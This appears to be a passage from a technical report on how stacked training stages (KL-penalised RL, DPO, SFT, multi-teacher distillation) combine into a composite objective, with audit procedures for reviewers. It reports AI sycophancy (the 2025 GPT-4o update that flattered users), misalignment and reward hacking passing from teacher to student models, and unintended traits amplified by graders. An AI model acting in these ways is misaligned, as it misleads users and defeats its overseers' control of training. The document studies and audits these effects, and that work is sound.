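A and C got the same reward, so A is still seven times as likely as C. Two answers that get the same reward keep the relative odds that earlier training gave them. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes KL-penalised training as a tilt that otherwise preserves the base policy.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief using evidence. The reference model is the prior, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence for each answer. Without the penalty there is no prior, and the ideal model gives only the answer with the highest reward, even if the reward is perfect.

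Korbak and colleagues' reading also separates two kinds of failure. The developer may have defined the wrong target distribution, or training may not have reached the right one. The formula describes only the target. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$.

### DPO has the same target

DPO's loss comes from solving this formula for the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability, any reward corresponds to some model, apart from a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect which model is best.

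In the example, suppose raters prefer B to A in 73 per cent of comparisons (the win rate for a one-point lead) and B to C equally often, and have no preference between A and C. With $\beta = 0.5$, DPO's target probabilities for A, B and C are then 0.31, 0.65 and 0.04, as before.

Under this equivalence, a 100 per cent win rate for B corresponds to an infinite lead in reward, and no positive $\beta$ can then stop B's probability from going to one. This happens easily, because when a dataset has only one comparison for each pair of answers, one answer in every pair has a 100 per cent win rate. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) note in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that IPO, a variant of DPO, keeps the reward bounded to avoid overfitting. The ledger should record how many raters judged each pair, as well as $\beta$.

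### Chaining the stages

Now suppose that stage 2 uses the output of stage 1 as its reference model. Substituting one formula into the other gives

$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1\,e^{r_2/\beta_2} \;\propto\; \pi_0\,e^{r_1/\beta_1}\,e^{r_2/\beta_2} \;=\; \pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2}{\beta_2}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Each further stage adds a term to the exponent:

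$$\pi_n \;\propto\; \pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{r_k}{\beta_k}\right)$$

A single stage that started from $\pi_0$ and maximised the sum of all the $r_k/\beta_k$, minus a KL penalty with coefficient 1, would have the same ideal result. For stages of this type, that sum is the composite objective in the strict sense. Each reward is weighted by $1/\beta_k$, and the order of the stages doesn't affect the ideal result because the terms can be added in any order.

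The weights depend on the scale of each reward as well as on $\beta$. Doubling every reward in a stage has the same effect as halving its $\beta$, so a reviewer can't tell from the $\beta$ column alone which stage had more weight.

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives the chain for a model that reads images as well as text and is trained with DPO on easy, then medium, then hard examples, with the same $\beta$ throughout. Wachi and colleagues prove a related result for helpfulness and safety. They look for the most helpful model whose average safety score $g$ reaches a set threshold. The solution is the helpfulness-trained model multiplied by $\exp(\lambda g/\beta)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on safety needed to meet the threshold. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness with coefficient $\beta$ and then for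 safety with coefficient $\beta/\lambda$. In theory, training in either order gives the same model as training for both at once.

Wachi and colleagues report that Alpaca-7B, a small open model, was more helpful and more harmless when trained with their method than with Safe RLHF, which handles both aims together. This is evidence that training in steps can work well, but it doesn't show that the order of the steps is irrelevant. Wachi and colleagues also note that their theorem holds only for the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, because the proof relies on exponentials turning sums into products.

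If a second stage in the three-answer example gives C a reward of 1 with $\beta = 0.25$, the factor for C is $e^4$, or about 54.6.

| Training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Reward for B only | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Reward for C only | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| Both, each stage penalised against the one before, in either order | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| B then C, with the second stage penalised against the starting model | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.86 |

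With both rewards applied, C becomes more probable than B, even though it started with half of B's probability and both received a reward of one point. C's reward has the smaller $\beta$, so it counts twice as much in the exponent.

### The reference model decides which rewards survive

The last row of the table covers the case where the developer keeps the original model as the reference throughout. The second stage still starts from the weights that the first stage produced, but the ideal solution depends on the reference model, not the starting point, so it is the same as if B had never had a reward. If training stopped early, the model would keep some trace of the first stage. The ledger needs separate columns for the starting checkpoint and the reference model, even though they look redundant when their entries match.

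The same reward can also have very different effects on different reference models. If the reference had given B a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.20, the stage that raised B to 0.65 would have raised it only to 0.13. In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) train a reward on one pretrained model and apply it to another when that model generates answers, which avoids repeating the fine-tuning. They prove that the two results stay close if the pretrained models are close and no answer's exponentiated reward is far above the average.

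Chijiwa and colleagues also show that every fine-tuned model equals its base model multiplied by some exponentiated reward. A reviewer can therefore find rewards that make the formula fit, however the developer trained the model. A good fit is evidence only if the rewards come from the training records or independent measurements.

Developers often run DPO on public comparisons between answers written by a model they don't have, so they can't use that model as the reference. Rafailov and colleagues advise them to train a substitute to imitate the preferred answers. The preferred answers then count twice, through the reference model and through the comparisons. A reader couldn't tell this from a ledger entry that listed the reference model only as "SFT model".

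### Supervised fine-tuning replaces the distribution

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows that minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of demonstrations to the model. The loss contains no reference model and no $\beta$. The divergence is zero when the model reproduces the demonstrations exactly, however it behaved before SFT.

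Suppose the demonstrations for the example prompt are half A, half B and never C. If SFT comes last and fits them exactly, the final probabilities are 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and neither reward affects the result. If SFT comes first, it replaces the starting model's proportions, and the two rewards then change the new distribution to 0.12, 0.88 and 0. C's reward counts twice as much as B's but has no effect, because it multiplies C's probability of zero by 54.6. If SFT came between the two rewards, it would erase the effect of the first and prevent the second from having any, so the result would again be 0.50, 0.50 and 0.

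SFT replaces a distribution, while KL-penalised reinforcement learning reweights one, and the result depends on the order in which they are applied. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states that reweighting can change the odds among answers that the base model supports, but cannot give probability to answers that it rules out.

A real network never assigns a probability of exactly zero, since its output layer gives every token some chance. But reinforcement learning works on answers the model has written. If C's probability is one in a million, C will almost certainly be missing from a group of 16 answers, and the reward can't raise the probability of an answer that never appears.

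Even a small amount of mixed data makes a difference. If one demonstration in ten came from the starting model's own distribution, the SFT target would be 0.52, 0.47 and 0.01, and the two rewards would then raise C to 0.12. Because SFT averages its data sources, an answer keeps some probability if any source contains it. The chained formula instead multiplies the stages, so one factor close to zero is enough to remove an answer.

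On-policy distillation belongs with SFT here, because its ideal result depends on the teacher alone. Earlier stages affect that result only if they also shaped the teacher.

The source of the answers matters most. Fan proves that SFT on the reference model's own answers, with each example weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, has the same target as KL-penalised reinforcement learning. In the example, every B answer would count 7.39 times. The reward then works like a mixture weight.

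### A combined objective from 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that the company trained to follow instructions, is a rare case of a developer writing several aims into one formula with coefficients. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call the method PPO-ptx. In this report's notation, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(s)\big]$$

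The first part is the usual reward with a KL penalty. The second is the negative of the pretraining loss, computed on text from GPT-3's original training data. The team added this second term because RLHF had lowered their first models' scores on public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuADv2 and DROP. It reduced these declines and made little difference to how often raters preferred the model's answers. It also limits how far optimizing the reward can change the model. The logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, so the model can't give zero probability to text that occurs in the pretraining data.

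The coefficients are $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 27.8$, and both are easy to misread. With $\beta = 0.02$, a one-point lead in reward adds 50 to an answer's log probability, which multiplies its odds by more than a billion billion. The reference model's preferences between two long answers can easily be as large, because an answer's log probability is a sum over its tokens. In a 200-token answer, 50 comes to 0.25 per token.

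The pretraining and reward terms have different units, so the value of $\gamma$ doesn't mean that pretraining mattered 27.8 times as much as the reward. Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining examples for every answer in the reinforcement learning and accumulated the gradients of both. The effective coefficient for each answer was therefore 27.8 if the code averaged over the pretraining examples, or about 222 if it summed over them.

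The formula also covers only one stage. Pretraining had already influenced the model through GPT-3, and again through the fine-tuning just before PPO, where a tenth of the data was pretraining text. The reward $r$ depends on what raters valued, but the formula doesn't show that their priorities differed between training and evaluation. During training they put helpfulness to the user first, while in the final evaluation the team asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

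### Where the formula fails in practice

Fan cautions that common methods, including PPO and GRPO, optimise substitutes that only approximate the KL-penalised objective. The size of the formula's error depends on the settings.

When $\beta$ is zero, the exponent $r/\beta$ is undefined, and the ideal model gives only answers with the highest reward. A tiny positive $\beta$ also keeps the starting model's odds among those answers. For example, if B and C both had a reward of 1 and A had a reward of 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67 for B and 0.33 for C, because the starting model favored B two to one. With $\beta$ at exactly zero, every split between B and C scores equally well, and the split that training reaches depends on the starting checkpoint, the answers sampled and the number of steps.

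**Early stopping.** The chained formula shows roughly how the number of steps can act as a substitute for $\beta$. If each update is treated as a tiny stage, penalised against the current model with a coefficient $b$, the exponent after $n$ updates is $nr/b$, so $n/b$ replaces $1/\beta$. With $b = 10$, 20 updates have the same effect as a full stage with $\beta = 0.5$, and 40 updates correspond to $\beta = 0.25$. Real updates are noisier and less regular, but the calculation suggests why the step count and learning rate matter so much when $\beta$ is zero.

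Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, find that GRPO departs from the exponential formula in two ways. First, it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which removes the scale of the reward. In a group of two, the better answer gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whether they differ by one point or a hundred. Second, GRPO's designers meant the penalty to estimate $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but where training settles it acts like $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Vojnovic and Yun call this the reverse KL divergence, but Wachi and colleagues use that name for the opposite direction, so a reviewer should copy the formula into the ledger instead of the name.

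Under their assumptions, with very large groups and no clipping, training settles where

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1-\hat A(y)/\beta}$$

and $\hat A(y)$ is the normalised advantage of the answer under the final model itself. Order now matters a great deal. Applied to the three answers with the same rewards and coefficients, this equation gives 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 if the reward for B comes first, and 0.01, 0.80 and 0.19 if the reward for C comes first.

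The last stage dominates largely because the normalisation gives rare successes the largest advantages. If a stage rewards one answer with 1 and the others with 0, it raises that answer's probability to at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, however unlikely the answer was before. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the default that Vojnovic and Yun cite from Hugging Face's TRL training library, the minimum is 0.998. The effect should be weaker in real training, because groups of 8 or 16 samples will often not include a rare answer. Correcting the penalty and dropping the division by the standard deviation would restore the exponential formula.

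**Clipping.** PPO and GRPO stop pushing up an answer's probability once it has risen by a set fraction (0.2 for InstructGPT) since the model wrote the answer. If C's probability could rise by at most 20 per cent per round, going from 0.10 to 0.71 would take 11 rounds. Vojnovic and Yun leave clipping out of their analysis because it has no effect when the steps are small enough. It mainly slows training, which matters if the developer stops after a few dozen steps.

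The network may be unable to produce the target distribution with any setting of its weights, as Korbak and colleagues point out. The formula also treats each prompt separately, as if training could change the answers to one without affecting the rest, so it contains no mixture weights for prompts. If training reached the ideal on every prompt, the proportions wouldn't matter, even if coding prompts outnumbered the others ten to one. They do matter in practice because all prompts share one set of weights and a limited number of training steps. Because the formula treats prompts separately, it also gives no prediction for prompts that were missing from a stage, though the stage may well have changed the answers to them.

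### Applying the formula to Nemotron-Cascade 2

The ledger for NVIDIA's model fits the formula only in part. The RLHF row is the only one with a $\beta$ above zero, so the reviewer has to judge the weight of the other reinforcement learning rows from their learning rates and step counts. The distillation row replaces the existing distribution with the teacher's. On mathematics prompts, the teacher was the fine-tuned checkpoint, so perfect distillation would undo whatever the two intervening stages had done to the answers.

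For RLHF, NVIDIA's report supports two values of $\beta$, 0.03 and 0. In the earlier length example, the shorter response scored half a point higher. Ignoring group normalisation, a $\beta$ of 0.03 means this lead adds about 17 to its log probability relative to the longer response. Over 1,000 tokens that is 0.017 per token, so the reference model's probabilities would still affect the result. With a $\beta$ of 0 they would have no effect, and the ideal model would give only the highest-scoring responses. However, training ran for so few steps that it probably did not come close to either target.

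The undisclosed choice of reference model could make a bigger difference. If it was the distilled checkpoint, RLHF built on all the earlier stages. If NVIDIA used the fine-tuned checkpoint, the penalty pulled the model back towards its state before instruction-following RL, multi-domain RL and distillation. The reviewer should ask which checkpoint was the reference, as well as the value of $\beta$.

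## Influences that the documents leave out

The chained formula multiplies only the factors recorded in the ledger, so it omits any influence that has no row there. These influences enter indirectly, through a teacher model, a learned grader, reused model outputs or the choice of a checkpoint. A developer can describe every loss correctly and still leave them out, sometimes because nobody at the company has noticed them. The reviewer should give each one a row marked "indirect".

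### Rewards inside the teachers

Some developers now finish training with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, training a separate specialist model for each group of skills and then combining the specialists into one student. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an example from Upstage, a Korean company, which took a 250-billion-parameter model through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and then trained twelve specialists. Eight cover reasoning, agents and tools. The other four cover instruction following, human preference, safety and abstention (declining to answer when unsure).

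In the final stage, the training program sends each prompt to one of the twelve teachers. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for all possible next tokens towards that teacher's. The stage's only objective is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Upstage added no reward for correct answers, partly because it considers each teacher's reward already implicit in that teacher's probabilities.

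The algebra supports this. Suppose a teacher $\pi_T$ is the ideal result of training a checkpoint $\pi_0$ on a reward $r_T$ with a KL penalty $\beta_T$. Substituting the formula for $\pi_T$ into the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T) \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta_T}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_T(y)\big] \;+\; \log Z$$

A student that minimises the left side also maximises $\mathbb{E}[r_T]-\beta_T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, the objective that produced the teacher. The description of the stage omits the reward, but the student is still trained towards it. Real teachers do not reach the optimum of this objective, so the student is trained towards the policy its teacher did reach.

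Upstage also argues that without a reward the student has nothing to hack. That is true of the distillation stage itself, but if a teacher had already learned to exploit a flaw in its own reward, the student would learn the same behavior by matching the teacher's probabilities.

Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) shows what can go into training a teacher. The company trained six teachers by reinforcement learning and a seventh, for software engineering, by supervised fine-tuning. During distillation it switched off the environment rewards and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Its version of the loss compares only the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the token the student wrote. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.2, training raises it with a strength of $\log 2$, or 0.69, when the teacher gives it 0.4, and lowers it with a strength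 of 1.39 when the teacher gives it 0.05.

That loss has no term for length, but the chat teacher's reward depended on it. For Korean prompts, a language model checked each answer against a list of faults, such as mixing in English words or being impolite, and an answer with any fault got zero. An answer without faults got 0.5 if it was under 256 tokens long, 1 if it was under 512, 1.5 if it was under 1,024, and 1 if it was longer. Motif Technologies reports that this mostly Korean training also improved instruction following in English, so a reviewer should check whether the length preference spread to English too.

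Another teacher learned when to abstain. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partial one, 0.333 for declining and 0 for a wrong one. Leaving partial answers aside, guessing earns a higher expected reward than declining once the chance of being right is above one in three. A hospital would probably want a much higher threshold. The one-in-three threshold is part of Motif 3's composite objective, but a reviewer who read only the distillation formula would miss it.

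The reviewer also needs to know how much weight each teacher had. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) combined six specialist teachers in domains where the average answer length ranged from 1,100 tokens for perception to 5,500 for general reasoning. With equal numbers of prompts, an average over all tokens would give general reasoning 30 per cent of the weight and perception 6 per cent. They instead averaged within each answer, then within each teacher's prompts, and then across teachers, so that every teacher had equal weight.

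This choice may have little effect on benchmark scores. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) averaged over all tokens and drew equal numbers of prompts from five domains. None of the other sampling schemes they tried did better, including one that drew fewer prompts from domains with long answers. But none of the five domains was safety. Refusals tend to be short, so a safety teacher could lose much of its weight in an average over tokens.

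The rule for assigning prompts matters for the same reason. A request for help with malware could go to the coding teacher or the safety teacher. If it goes to the coding teacher, the student learns to refuse only if that teacher still refuses after its own training.

To check this route, the reviewer should draw up a separate ledger for each teacher. If the developer gives access to the teacher $\pi_T$ and its starting checkpoint $\pi_0$, the reviewer can also compute $\log(\pi_T/\pi_0)$ for two answers to the same prompt. The difference between the two values shows which answer the teacher's training favoured, and by how much. Pairs of answers that differ mainly in length, or in how firmly they refuse, would reveal preferences like those Motif 3's chat teacher learned.

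### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, which researchers call subliminal learning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy chose the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before fine-tuning.

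The same happened with more serious traits. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make a model give hostile or harmful answers on other subjects. This teacher model then wrote out reasoning for school mathematics problems, and the team discarded wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned. A student trained on what remained gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 8 per cent of the time, compared with under 1 per cent for students of normal teachers.

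A short calculation shows why this can happen. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let training move the teacher by a small step $\Delta$. On any input the teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student learns to match those outputs under a squared-error loss, its own step points along $J^{\top}J\Delta$, and

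$$\Delta\cdot\big(J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. The result depends on the shared starting weights, and in their experiments traits passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched bases. The result gives only the direction of a small step, so a reviewer can't use it to predict how strong the effect will be after a full training run.

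Later studies disagree about how far the effect extends. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested small open models using LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by training a small add-on to the weights and leaving the originals fixed. Transfer was strongest when the add-on was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also finds subliminal learning only with low-rank training, the family of methods that includes LoRA.

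The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, the student mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training. Without a system prompt, it did so in 13 per cent, close to the untrained model's 9 per cent. A reviewer who tests with a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

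Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested on-policy distillation, where the student never sees text written by the teacher. Misalignment still passed to the student, and more strongly than under supervised fine-tuning. When the teacher was held fixed, the choice of prompts affected how much misalignment the student acquired. The teacher determined which kinds of task showed the most misalignment. These experiments used LoRA, so the objection from Nief and colleagues still applies. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that a preference for lions also passes through on-policy distillation in Pythia-160M, a very small open model.

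For models like Solar Open 2 and Motif 3, this evidence is mixed. The teachers and the student come from the same checkpoint, which favours transfer. But Motif Technologies trained most of Motif 3's weights directly, and Nief and colleagues found no transfer under those conditions. A reviewer should therefore test for inherited traits rather than assume them. The developer can do this by distilling a second student from the teachers' common starting checkpoint, using the same prompts. Any trait that only the first student has must come from the specialists' training.

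When the teacher has a different base model from the student, as with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in Nemotron-Cascade 2, hidden transfer is less of a concern, but the student still learns the teacher's visible style and mistakes. A model can also influence training by selecting existing data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects preference data by how well each item agrees with a teacher prompted with a trait. The ledger should therefore include the models that filtered the data as well as those that generated it.

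### When a grader favours an unintended trait

A learned grader gives higher scores to whatever went with good answers in its training data, which can include traits nobody meant to reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for such a trait to grow. They use it to study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the condition applies to any trait that can be measured in an answer.

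Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The best model under a KL penalty is $\pi^*=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model. The trait's rate under $\pi^*$ is therefore the reference model's average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the original rate gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

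The trait increases if and only if it correlates positively with the exponentiated reward across the starting model's answers. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so their $e^{\beta r}$ is $e^{r/\beta}$ here, and a large β in their paper means strong optimisation.

For a trait that is either present or absent, let $p$ be its original rate, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with and without it. Training changes the rate by $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)/Z$, so it multiplies the odds of the trait by $m_1/m_0$. Suppose 1 per cent of answers have the trait and the grader scores them half a point higher than the rest. Training then raises the rate to 2.7 per cent if $\beta=0.5$ and to 60 per cent if $\beta=0.1$.

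Comparing average scores is enough to tell whether the trait will become more common when $\beta$ is large, but it can give the wrong answer when $\beta$ is small, because the exponential then gives so much weight to the highest scores. Suppose answers without the trait always score 1, while those with it score 0 nine times out of ten and 4 the rest of the time. Answers with the trait average only 0.4, and the trait becomes rarer with $\beta=4$, but its odds more than double with $\beta=1$.

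Shapira and colleagues measured rewards across several models, datasets and ways of introducing bias. They found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that these reward gaps predicted the direction in which behaviour moved. They trace the gaps to raters who prefer answers that agree with them. To correct for this, they propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model.

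### The goblin case

The best public example of an unintended reward comes from OpenAI. *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52 per cent. OpenAI was checking for verbal tics because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar. It included these two words only because a safety researcher had come across a few examples, and the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

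Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could then choose. Its system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, nearly 80 times as many of these mentions as other responses. The prompt explained some of this, but the word had become more common with successive models, so OpenAI suspected that training was contributing.

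OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from the reinforcement learning runs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI said, "We unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures."

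OpenAI applied this reward only to training prompts with the Nerdy personality, but found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion on prompts without that personality. The chained formula treats each prompt separately, so it can't predict this spread.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet goblins appeared in its output more often than in GPT-5.4's output without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the creature references.

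The evidence for the reward's role is good but not conclusive. The 76.2 per cent figure counts datasets and doesn't measure how far ahead the creature answers were. Transfer would explain the parallel rise with and without the personality, but so would another cause that affected both. OpenAI doesn't report the most direct test, which would have been to train a model without the reward and see whether the goblins still appeared.

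A reviewer can turn the investigation into a general procedure:

1. Write a detector for the suspected trait and check a sample of its hits by hand. OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.
2. Collect several answers to each prompt from the stage's starting checkpoint, and keep the prompts that have answers both with and without the trait.
3. Score the answers with each reward separately, because a combined score can hide the one responsible.
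4. Find the average gap within each prompt, then within each dataset, and record its size as well as its sign.
5. Repeat the comparison with $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of $r$, to match the covariance identity.
6. Edit the trait out of some answers, change nothing else, and score them again.
7. Follow the trait's rate from checkpoint to checkpoint, on prompts where the reward applied and on prompts where it didn't.

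The editing step separates the trait from other traits that occur with it. Playful answers probably mention goblins more often, so a reward for playfulness would favour answers that mention goblins even if the word itself had no effect on the grader's score. Editing also helps with rare traits. If 1 per cent of answers have the trait, a group of 16 answers to a prompt will include it only about 15 per cent of the time, but a reviewer can make as many edited pairs as necessary.

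The procedure works only for a trait that someone already suspects. Finding an unsuspected trait is harder, and researchers have studied the problem by auditing models with planted objectives.

### How a new signal weakened an old one

A reward can do harm even if the developer chose it deliberately and it usually works. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later.

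OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes, including a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward probably favoured sycophancy directly. OpenAI also believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

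The covariance identity shows how separate tests of each change can all come out well even when the changes together increase sycophancy. When optimisation is weak, the change in a trait is roughly $\operatorname{Cov}(g,r)/\beta$, and the covariances of separate rewards add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary reward has a covariance of −0.10 with agreement, and three new rewards have +0.04 each. With any one of them the total is −0.06, and with any two it is −0.02, so sycophancy still falls. With all three it is +0.02, and sycophancy rises. The example is simplified, since some of OpenAI's changes concerned memory and fresher data instead of rewards.

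A ledger entry that lists the rewards without their weights would miss this kind of problem, because the primary reward was still in place with its definition unchanged. The reviewer should ask for the weight of every reward before and after each update, then run the goblin procedure on the combined reward as well as on each part.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". In both of its accounts, the company applied the rewards where it intended, but they favoured the wrong behaviour. A bug can also apply a reward to the wrong prompts or reverse its sign. The reviewer should ask for internal incident reports and a list of every reward that the developer removed, corrected or reweighted, including those that affected only earlier versions, because a reward removed from the current recipe may still have shaped the data or the teachers.

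### Model outputs reused as training data

The model kept mentioning goblins after the reward ended because of a feedback loop in its training. Reinforcement learning had rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. Some of its answers then went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, which made goblins even more likely. The loss for that stage has no reward term, so the only record of the reward's influence is the choice of examples.

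Developers often generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a second identity for this method. If the developer keeps the best of $N$ answers, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=N\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\;U^{N-1}\big)$$

where $U$ is the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Suppose 1 per cent of answers mention goblins, all of them score in the top half, and the developer keeps the best of eight. The winner nearly always comes from the top half, so about 2 per cent of the kept answers mention goblins. If the developer fine-tunes the model on them and does the same again, the rate goes to 4 per cent and then to 8.

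Solar Open 2's office tasks show how one standard can influence two stages of training. Language models and programs graded each attempt against a rubric. Upstage used the resulting record both to choose attempts for supervised fine-tuning and to derive rewards for reinforcement learning. A fault in the rubric would therefore affect both stages, and a reviewer who treated them as independent would underestimate its effect.

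A model that the developer discards can still influence the final model. Motif Technologies first trained a preliminary version of Motif 3, looked for the decisions where it tended to fail, and generated corrected examples of them. The company then went back to the pretrained checkpoint and trained the final model on the enlarged dataset. None of the preliminary model's weights were kept, but its failures determined which examples were added. The rest of the fine-tuning data came mainly from NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets, so Motif 3's composite objective also includes indirect terms from the models that NVIDIA used to write and filter those datasets.

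Developers can reuse model outputs as early as pretraining. Upstage set the ratio of real to synthetic data in its main pretraining mix at 4 to 6. A ledger entry of "web, code and mathematics" would leave out the models that generated most of that mix.

To check this, the reviewer can search the data for the trait, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, and compare how often it appears in answers written by people, model-written answers that the developer kept, and answers that the developer rejected. If the trait is more common in the kept answers than in the rejected ones, the selection favours it. The reviewer should first ask for a record of which model wrote each example, and with which reward, because the comparison requires it.

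Deleting the examples that show the trait may not be enough, because successive versions of a model often share a base, which is the condition for subliminal learning. Askin and colleagues cite work on production training in which removing the episodes of reward hacking did not remove the misalignment that resulted from them. After any filtering, the developer should measure the trait again in the retrained model.

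### Choosing among checkpoints

A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best score also favours every trait that correlates with a high score. The identity for the best of $N$ answers also applies to choosing the best of $N$ checkpoints.

Suppose the sycophancy rates of twenty checkpoints have a standard deviation of two percentage points and a correlation of 0.5 with the score. The best of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest score would raise sycophancy by about 1.9 percentage points on average. The real effect would usually be smaller because checkpoints from one run resemble each other, but the developer may make a similar choice at the end of every stage.

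Motif Technologies chose the checkpoint for its professional-work teacher by periodically testing on held-out tasks. Liang and colleagues chose their checkpoint on a validation set, with a Qwen model judging the responses. If the judge rates a certain style higher, checkpoint selection passes that bias on to the final model, even if the judge never supplied a reward.

Merging checkpoints involves both selecting them and changing the weights. After Upstage extended its model to long documents, the average score on more than 50 tests fell slightly. The company selected four intermediate checkpoints and merged them, and the merged model scored higher than any single checkpoint.

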